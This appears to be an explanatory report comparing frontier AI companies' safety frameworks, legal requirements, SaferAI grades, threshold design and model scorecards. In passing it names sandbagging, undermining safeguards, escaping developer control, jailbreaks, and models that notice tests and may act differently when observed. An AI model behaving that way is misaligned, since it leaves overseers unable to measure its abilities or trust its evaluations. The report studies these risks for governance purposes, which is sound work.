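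Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated research.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports and the roadmap but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in the policy that it would not follow in practice, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The argument for honesty is reasonable, but the change also means that the most careful-sounding passages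 of the policy are now advice to the industry rather than promises by Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is shorter and closer to the if-then pattern. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model is *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented routes. In biology, for instance, a High model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

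OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capability, so the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has.

OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm than the law does. Its safety framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California, where the threshold is 50, but would not meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal compliance, that this document and its safety framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

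OpenAI sets no threshold for some dangers. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons, sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test), self-replication and the undermining of safeguards as research topics. It promises to study these and develop ways of measuring them, but no result would automatically stop a release.

#### Who decides, and who checks

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision, which the board can reverse, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only in-house if they represent a substantial increase in capability.

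OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. It promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead with each major release, though it may summarise or redact these. The Safety Advisory Group also considers changes to the framework, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether to make them. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year.

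*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI's leadership could decide that a filter would "sufficiently minimize" a risk whether it stopped 90 per cent or 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests.

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. This is close to Anthropic's argument about marginal risk, but Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve such a decision beforehand.

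#### The rewrite

OpenAI had two reasons to revisit its framework in the summer of 2026, both cited in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level, and referred readers to the April 2025 framework for the threshold.

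OpenAI has since announced several practices that go further than that framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It said it was still writing a framework to codify this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate safeguards for research, in-house use and public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and reviews each model before it passes from one stage to the next.

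These practices, which OpenAI announced on its website, are more concrete than most of the Preparedness Framework. They are also easier to drop, because OpenAI's process for changing the framework does not apply to them. California's penalty for violating a framework may not cover them either.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk if Google added no further safeguards. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these trigger a proportionate assessment and response once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

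The lower tier addresses a weakness of single thresholds. Alder's framework would require no extra filters for a model that took over the simulated network in four of ten attempts, but the full set for one that succeeded in five. With a tracked level at, say, three in ten, Alder would have to start work on its safeguards earlier, and an error of one attempt would matter less.

Google's framework covers more kinds of risk than Anthropic's or OpenAI's: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Google added the manipulation threshold in version 3.0, in September 2025. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* quotes the threshold as covering models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings. Neither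 Anthropic nor OpenAI has such a threshold, although the EU's Code requires signatories to assess this risk.

Version 3.1 also raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which starts from RAND's level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Under the EU's Code, companies should plan for roughly the same attackers. In version 3.0 Google recommended higher levels for models that automate AI research, but it presented its security levels as what the whole field should adopt. Anthropic treats its most demanding security standard the same way.

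Google says less about its procedures. Version 3.0 of its framework left decisions to internal governance bodies and extended the company's safety reviews to large-scale in-house use of models that had reached a critical level for AI research. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". In version 3.0, Google said only that it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. Google does publish test results with its models, but in that version it did not commit to a schedule like Anthropic's. It has issued four versions of the framework since May 2024, about one every eight months.

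### The three frameworks against the legal minimum

The notes in brackets compare each promise with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. "Short of" means only that the voluntary text does not meet the duty. The company may still meet it in a separate legal document or in practice.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks with thresholds** | Chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, automated research (short of both: no cyber threshold) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, self-improvement (short of SB 53: higher bar for harm; short of the Code: no manipulation threshold) | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment (beyond SB 53) |
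| **Response to a threshold** | Stated safeguards and a public explanation; delay only in two situations (possibly short of the Code) | Safeguards before release at High; halt at Critical until standards exist (beyond SB 53) | Early response at tracked levels, fuller safeguards at critical ones (beyond SB 53) |
| **Weight security** | ASL-3, which since 2025 has excluded sophisticated insiders (short of the Code) | A security standard for High models | Level 2+ for misuse risks, including insiders (beyond SB 53) |
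| **In-house models** | Public analysis within 30 days if one is significantly riskier (beyond both) | Covers major in-house agents | Safety review before large-scale use at critical AI research levels (version 3.0) |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve marginal-risk cases | Leadership, on internal advice; board can reverse | Internal governance bodies |
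| **Outside review** | Published review of reasoning in some cases; yearly check of procedures (beyond both). External model tests "as appropriate" (short of the Code) | When OpenAI judges it warranted and feasible (short of the Code) | "Where required or appropriate" (short of the Code) |
| **Publication** | Risk Report every three to six months (beyond both) | Results and reasons with major releases | Aims to alert governments in serious cases (version 3.0; short of SB 53) |
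| **Changes** | Published by the day they take effect (beyond SB 53); no fixed yearly review (short of SB 53) | Yearly review | Periodic revision |

The lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's main policy is the most surprising gap, because California and the EU both name cyberattacks among the risks a framework must address. Anthropic assesses its models' hacking ability, but the policy does not commit it to any response when a model reaches a particular level.

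The doubt about the Code in the second row concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that a company's own models add. Under the Code, signatories may go ahead only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic's policy lets the company continue when risk across the industry is high, provided that its own models add little to it and that the board and trust agree. The AI Office might accept that as a reason to call the risk acceptable, or it might object that the risk is still high even if others contribute to it. OpenAI's escape clause raises the same problem.

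Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks also omit many routine compliance requirements, such as California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Anthropic does go further than SB 53 in protecting staff who raise concerns. It lets any employee, not only those who work on safety, anonymously report a suspected breach of its policy, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

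### One model under all three frameworks

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The worry is that such a model would help build a better one, which would then do the same, until capabilities grew faster than anyone could test them. For example, a company might train a model, keep it in-house, and use it to make two years' progress in one.

#### Has the model crossed the threshold?

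**Anthropic** would probably say yes. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. If in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years in one would multiply that gain by itself:

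$$3 \times 3 = 9, \qquad 9 \times 9 = 81$$

The baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the work. The July 2026 revision clarified that the overall pace has to rise. If progress without AI would have slowed by half, and AI brought it back to the old speed, the threshold would not be met, however much of the research the models did.

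**OpenAI** would probably rate the same model High but not Critical. High requires a model to help OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold speed-up in model development that lasts several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from o1 to o3 would have to take about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, whereas at double speed it would take about ten weeks.

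Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google would assess whether AI had substantially accelerated progress from historical rates. Doubling the rate would presumably count. A separate, higher level covered models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

#### What would each company have to do?

At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires stronger security for the model's weights, but not a pause or any safeguards on how staff use the model. If the speed-up reached fivefold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had defined suitable safeguards. This is the strictest wording in any of the three frameworks, but OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough. It released Astra with stronger protections after rating it Critical for cybersecurity.

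Google would carry out a safety review before using the model widely in-house, and its tracked levels should prompt some work before then. Anthropic would have to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, test the model's alignment systematically and publish the results. Of the three, only Anthropic clearly promises to tell the public about a model that is never released.

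SB 53 would add little here. The act lists ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and none of them mentions AI research. A model that speeds up research therefore matters under the act only if it could also cause harm in one of the listed ways, such as by escaping its developer's control. Even then, the state would receive a confidential summary, and the public would see no scorecard until the model was deployed.

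#### Anthropic's own case

Part of this example has already happened. On 5 November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's test is not quite the same, because it compares the present with a time before AI contributed much. Five days later, the company told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

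The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, in which it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card judges only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also takes into account the progress Anthropic expects from later models.

The difference affects Anthropic's obligations. Its policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no existing model has, this requirement may not apply yet. The policy's summary table lists outside review among the company's plans at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the table adds no commitments beyond those in the other sections.

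The promise to delay probably doesn't apply either. It could cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if the company also had clear evidence that no competitor was about to build one, or strong evidence that every such competitor had its risks under control. With OpenAI and Google working at the same frontier, Anthropic would struggle to show either. So although Anthropic has announced that it met the most serious threshold in its policy, the policy lets it carry on.

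## What should a safety framework contain?

Whether that freedom is a fault in Anthropic's policy depends on what a framework is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) distinguishes two uses. A company can use its framework to work out how to manage risks that nobody has managed before, in which case loose wording does little harm. Outsiders can also use it to judge whether the company is prepared and keeps its commitments, which requires commitments specific enough to check. California relies on the second use when it penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework.

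Companies mostly agree on which topics a safety framework should cover. Besides capability thresholds, METR found eight elements that recur across the twelve frameworks it compared. All twelve cover safeguards on use, accountability and future updates, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine say when or how often the company will test its models. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven address elicitation. These counts show only whether a framework mentions a topic. For example, METR includes OpenAI among the nine that cover the timing of tests, but Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI zero for how often it promises to repeat them.

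### SaferAI's grades

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management. They graded the same twelve companies on 65 criteria, in four groups that each count for a quarter of the total:

- *Risk identification*: does the company classify known risks, look for unknown ones and trace how each could lead to harm?
- *Risk analysis and evaluation*: does it state how much risk it will accept, and turn that into thresholds for both dangerous abilities and safeguards?
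- *Risk treatment*: does it specify its safeguards and security, and check that they keep working?
- *Risk governance*: who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what does the public learn?

Each framework received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It scored 0 if it never mentioned the matter, 50 if it covered it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 if it could hardly be improved. Firm promises scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher graded the first three groups of criteria, another graded governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. They published a rationale for each of the 780 grades.

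| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
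| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best of all twelve** | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best text any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

The twelve companies shared some weaknesses. None scored above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed, although OpenAI's first framework had promised a dedicated workstream for this. None gave a probability for the harm it was willing to risk. None scored above 10 per cent for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for instance what share of jailbreaks may succeed. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6 per cent. All twelve scored zero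 for promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

These grades apply to the framework versions that were current at the time of grading. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2, from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Google DeepMind's grade is for version 3.0, which had no tracked levels.

### How far to trust the grades

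The ranking depends on the weights. Anthropic ranks first only because of its governance grade. On the other three groups, OpenAI averages 33 per cent and Anthropic 29, so OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total instead of 25. Without governance, Google DeepMind would also overtake G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write (the paper discloses this). Small gaps mean little in any case, since the paper's main table gives OpenAI the best grade for risk analysis and its appendix gives Meta the best. The finding that grades are low is more reliable. The highest grade any company got in any group is Anthropic's 49 per cent for governance, so no reweighting of the four groups could raise a company's total to 50 per cent.

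A harder problem is the standard, which SaferAI adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators can set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work to that limit because an aircraft has a defined use and decades of accident records, neither of which a general-purpose model has. The older industries also disagree about how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances accepted a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels accepted one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

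Stelling and colleagues reply that AI needs more planning than aviation did, because the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. That is a fair reason to aim high, but it doesn't supply the missing methods. Their results suggest that the comparison works for governance, where the best texts combined would score 75 per cent, so companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits now. In risk analysis the combined best is 28 per cent, and the industry probably doesn't yet know how to meet the criteria.

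The study also graded only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company that writes little scores worse than a careless one that writes well. It checked whether a process exists, not how good it is, so Alder would get the same marks for a cyber threshold of nine successes in ten as for five in ten. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers got the top grade. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easy to make promises about abilities their models are nowhere near having. The grades are more useful for showing readers what to look for in a framework than for ranking companies by safety.

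### Tolerance, thresholds and margins

A framework should start with a risk tolerance, meaning how much harm the company will accept and at what probability. Without one, nobody can say whether a threshold is set correctly, and "acceptable" comes to mean whatever risk remains after the safeguards the company chose to build.

The risk tolerance should cover the total risk from all categories. If Alder accepts a yearly chance of one in 1,000 for a cyber catastrophe, the same for a biological one and the same for loss of control, it has accepted a total of about three in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that company frameworks seldom explain how to add risks up. The framework also has to specify a baseline for marginal risk, which many companies measure against different things: human experts, their own last model or a rival's.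 If five models in a row each add 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, each increase looks modest against the previous model, but the total risk grows by 61 per cent.

Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving capability thresholds from the tolerance. The company sets a tolerance, maps the steps from an ability to a harm, and finds the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the tolerance. Suppose Alder will accept a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that its model helps cause a billion-dollar cyberattack. It guesses that 20 criminal groups a year would try, that the model would get each group into a large company's network with probability *p*, and that one such break-in in 10,000 would do a billion dollars of damage. The threshold is the value of *p* that uses up the tolerance:

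$$20 \times p \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}, \qquad p = 0.5$$

A threshold of five successes in ten could come from this calculation. Publishing the calculation would let outsiders challenge its weakest part, the guess about damage. If one break-in in 1,000 does that much damage, the threshold drops to one success in 20.

Thresholds need measurable indicators. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves open how much acceleration counts and which historical period is the baseline.

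The trigger should sit below the danger level because test results are noisy and because a model's performance can improve after testing. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50 per cent will score four or fewer out of ten about 38 per cent of the time, and so fall below Alder's threshold by chance. If Alder ran 100 attempts and acted at 35 successes, it would miss the same model less than once in 1,000 tests. Users may also find better tools and prompts after a model goes on sale. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code calls for a margin to cover such improvements, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail, and that companies often leave it out. Regular retesting keeps the margin from running out. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance grew sixfold, whichever came first.

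### Safeguards, security and in-house use

A company should decide on its safeguards before a model crosses the threshold. Good filters take time to build, and a team that starts in launch week will be tempted to call whatever it has sufficient. Publishing the plans early also gives outsiders time to object. But many frameworks promise only to "develop" protections when they are needed.

One reasonable defence of this is that methods change quickly, and a company that named its filter technology in 2024 might now be stuck with a bad one. A framework can avoid that problem by committing to a result and leaving the method open, for example by promising that no more than one dangerous request in 100 will get through. Ziosi and colleagues add an order of preference from older industries, in which a design that cannot do the harm is preferred to guards, and guards are preferred to warnings. For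 AI, the closest equivalent to a safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can keep a model from gaining knowledge in complex fields such as biology, but that it works less well on simpler tendencies such as abusive language.

A safety framework should specify which attackers the developer's security must defeat and how that standard rises with the model's abilities, because no safeguard on use matters once someone else has the weights. The twelve frameworks differed more on security than on any other kind of safeguard. Amazon described its security in nearly three pages, including its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards." A company can publish its level of security and have an outside auditor confirm the details, since publishing too many of them could help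 a thief.

A safety framework should cover in-house use, because companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them. This is a gap in SaferAI's list, which has no separate criterion for it. Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases. They suggest drawing on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and for research on nuclear reactors. At a minimum, a framework should specify which staff may use an unreleased model, for what work, with what monitoring, and who can switch it off.

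### Decisions, reviewers and amendments

A framework should assign each decision to a named person or post, so that after a bad release nobody can say it was another team's decision. Most of the twelve frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead, but far fewer give anyone the job of objecting. SaferAI looks for a senior risk officer who runs the process but doesn't own the risk, much as a bank separates the people who make loans from those who check them. The median grade for having such an officer was zero. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned 90 per cent as an advisory body but only 50 per cent for its power to challenge decisions, because leadership can decide without it.

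Outside review is useful only if the reviewer is free to reach conclusions the developer dislikes. Ziosi and colleagues describe many "external" assessments as hybrids, in which the developer picks the assessor, pays for the work, sets its scope and may be able to block publication. A framework should therefore specify who chooses the reviewers, what they can see and whether they may publish. It should also specify whether they assess the quality of the framework or only the developer's compliance with it. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits, but those audits, like the ones Illinois will require, check only compliance.

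SaferAI has no separate criterion for amendments either, although its researchers found that xAI weakened several of its commitments between February and August 2025 by changing "would" to "may", without a clear justification. Publishing the reasons for a change helps, but when the change takes effect matters more. The simplest protection is to let a company tighten its rules at any time but loosen them only for models it has not begun to train. Under this rule, Alder could raise its threshold to nine in ten for future models, but not for the model that has just scored seven.

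### Numbers or judgement?

Koessler and colleagues argue the case for numerical limits on risk. A company that expresses every danger in expected deaths or dollars can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Choosing the limit before seeing the risk estimate also makes it harder for the company to talk itself into accepting a bad result.

The case against numerical risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed. A company that wants to launch a model also has an incentive to estimate the risk as low, and a precise number makes its guess look more rigorous than it is. Test scores can be unreliable too, because small changes in a prompt can change them. Microsoft's framework, excerpted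 by METR, uses qualitative thresholds because of the "nascent and evolving understanding" of how to assess such risks.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what the number measures. Alder can count break-ins on a test network today, but it cannot measure the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. In the calculation above, changing one guess moved the threshold tenfold. It therefore seems right for now to follow Koessler and colleagues, who recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions, and giving the estimates more weight if they become more reliable.

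A threshold can be checkable without being a number. One of Meta's thresholds describes a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without help. Experts could disagree about borderline cases, but they would know what capability they were judging, which is less clear with a term like "meaningful uplift".

Managers should preferably use their own judgement only to be more cautious than the test result requires. They should be free to hold back a model that scores below the threshold if something else about it worries them, but not to release one that scores above it because they have come to doubt the test. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, which will put a company in a close race at a disadvantage. But without this restriction, managers could override the threshold whenever it was inconvenient.

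### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose Alder's framework contains this sentence:

> Alder will apply appropriate safeguards if the risk is significant.

Nobody could show that Alder had broken this commitment, because Alder decides what is significant and what is appropriate. The wording is at least mandatory, since it says "will". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's text by whether they require, encourage or merely allow a practice, and for whom. The conclusion in its title is about what the text guarantees, not what OpenAI does. The same sorting works on any framework, and a clause that only allows something can be deleted without loss.

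The first repair is to replace "significant" with something countable, using the safety margin worked out earlier:

> If a model takes over the test network without human help in at least 35 of 100 attempts, Alder will apply appropriate safeguards.

Alder could still keep the score down by testing lazily. So the clause has to fix the test as well:

> Alder will run this test before any release and every three months afterwards. Testers will use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, give it standard hacking tools and allow at least 24 hours for each attempt.

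"Appropriate" is the next word to go. The replacement needs a result that the safeguards must achieve, a judge other than Alder, and a consequence if they fall short:

> If the model reaches 35, Alder will withhold or withdraw it until its filters stop at least 99 per cent of the requests in a test set that an outside tester writes and keeps secret from Alder. Until then, only staff who test or secure the model may use it.

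An outsider still could not see any of this happen, and Alder could still rewrite the figures the night before launch. Two more sentences deal with the evidence and the decision, and two with amendments:

> The outside tester will publish both results before the release. The head of safety must approve the release in writing, and nobody may overrule a refusal. Alder may tighten these figures at any time. It may loosen them only for models it has not begun to train, and must publish its reasons first.

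Suppose the model takes over the network in 70 of 100 attempts, the filters stop 97 per cent of the test requests, and Alder releases it anyway. A journalist with the tester's report and the release date could show that Alder had broken its promise. Under the original sentence, Alder would have called 97 per cent appropriate, and the journalist could not have shown that it had broken its promise.

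The new clause is longer and less comfortable, and its figures are only illustrative. It could also be too weak. If each disguised request has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filters, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Alder could therefore comply fully and still sell a dangerous model. But critics could now challenge the 99 per cent figure and say what it should be instead.

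## What should a model scorecard contain?

The journalist could catch Alder only because an outside tester had published the model's score and the share of dangerous requests its filters stopped. A scorecard should let readers check every safety claim in this way. Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help with weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which compared eight companies' cards, found no methods, scope or risk classification in it, so readers could not check Meta's claim.

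Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require a system card at deployment that summarises the company's test procedures, results and required safeguards. That is a workable minimum for a law, though a developer might meet it with two paragraphs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) goes much further, setting out 28 reporting criteria developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

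STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons, though most of it would also apply to other dangers. A card earns a point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a company could run a poor test and still get full marks if readers could tell from the card that the test was poor. The information has to be in the card itself, even if the company has published it elsewhere.

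### The fields

The card should identify the exact version of the model behind each score and how it differs from the one on sale. A developer saves many snapshots of a model during training, and may also make a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards and release the finished model in several forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model with different safeguards. A model that refuses questions looks less capable than it would be for someone with a jailbreak. But removing the refusals can make a model worse at the task, so McCaslin and colleagues prefer testing it both with and without them.

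For each threat, the card should describe who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. STREAM's sample wording describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. A reader can then ask whether the test measures anything that would hold such a group back.

The card should also say which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability being tested, and whether the company chose those scores before testing. STREAM's example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill. If a card reports only "passed" or "failed", readers can't see that one result is stronger evidence than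 the other.

For each test, readers need the number of questions, the answer format, a sample question and the grading method. A model gets some marks on multiple-choice questions by guessing, and automated graders can favour models from their own family.

The card should list the tools, prompts, time and attempts that testers allowed for elicitation. The right settings depend on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company tested for disallowed content at the lowest reasoning setting, which reflects most use, and tested capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

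A scorecard should also give readers something to compare each score with. Without the human experts' average of 22 per cent, a reader could mistake Claude Mythos 5.1's 58 per cent on a virology test for a mediocre result. The scorecard should describe the comparison group too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives 36.4 per cent, the 80th percentile among 12 PhD scientists, as the indicative threshold for one laboratory test. In a group that small, a few people near the top determine the figure, and another dozen scientists might have produced a noticeably different one. Scores from earlier models are easier to obtain than human scores and show how fast the ability is growing.

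STREAM also asks developers to report the reasons for their threshold decision, what evidence would show it to be wrong, any notable disagreement over the results, and how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment.

STREAM covers capability tests, so the scorecard's remaining fields have to come from elsewhere. For safeguards, the scorecard should report how often the model refuses high-risk prompts and how often it answers safe ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model refused 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 per cent of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts. The scorecard should also state which safeguards were on during the test, since a model's own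 refusals and a separate filter can fail independently.

The card should name the outside testers and state what access they had and for how long, who paid them, and whether they could publish freely. SecureBio published its own report, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI's summary of it.

Finally, the card should describe known failures, how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and whether it acted differently when it did. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models had. The card may still miss cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

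### What a bare score hides

Suppose a model fails a task ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself ten times. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the success rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

So ten straight failures are still compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. More attempts bring the limit down:

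| Attempts, all failures | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A card that reports only "the model did not succeed" could rest on any of these rows.

An attacker who succeeds in 26 per cent of attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. At 6 per cent, the chance is about one in four. Whether the rate for a single attempt or for several is more informative depends on how much a failure sets the attacker back. Someone guessing a password can fail many times and lose little, but a failed biology experiment may waste weeks, so the single-attempt rate is more informative there.

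These limits account for chance but not for weak testing. Suppose Alder tests a smaller model on its simulated network, without hacking tools, and the model fails all ten attempts. The upper limit of 26 per cent is below Alder's trigger of 35 successes in 100, so Alder could declare the model safe and cite the statistics in support. A new tester then supplies standard tools and the model succeeds in 41 of 100 attempts, an ability that even a thousand attempts without the tools might not have revealed.

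Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two versions of a test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. In the first, it had a two-hour limit on its use of tools. In the second, it had 24 hours, twice the text allowance and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Smaller changes to a test can also affect scores. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 per cent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and a reader who saw only one set of scores should not treat the gap between the models as meaningful either.

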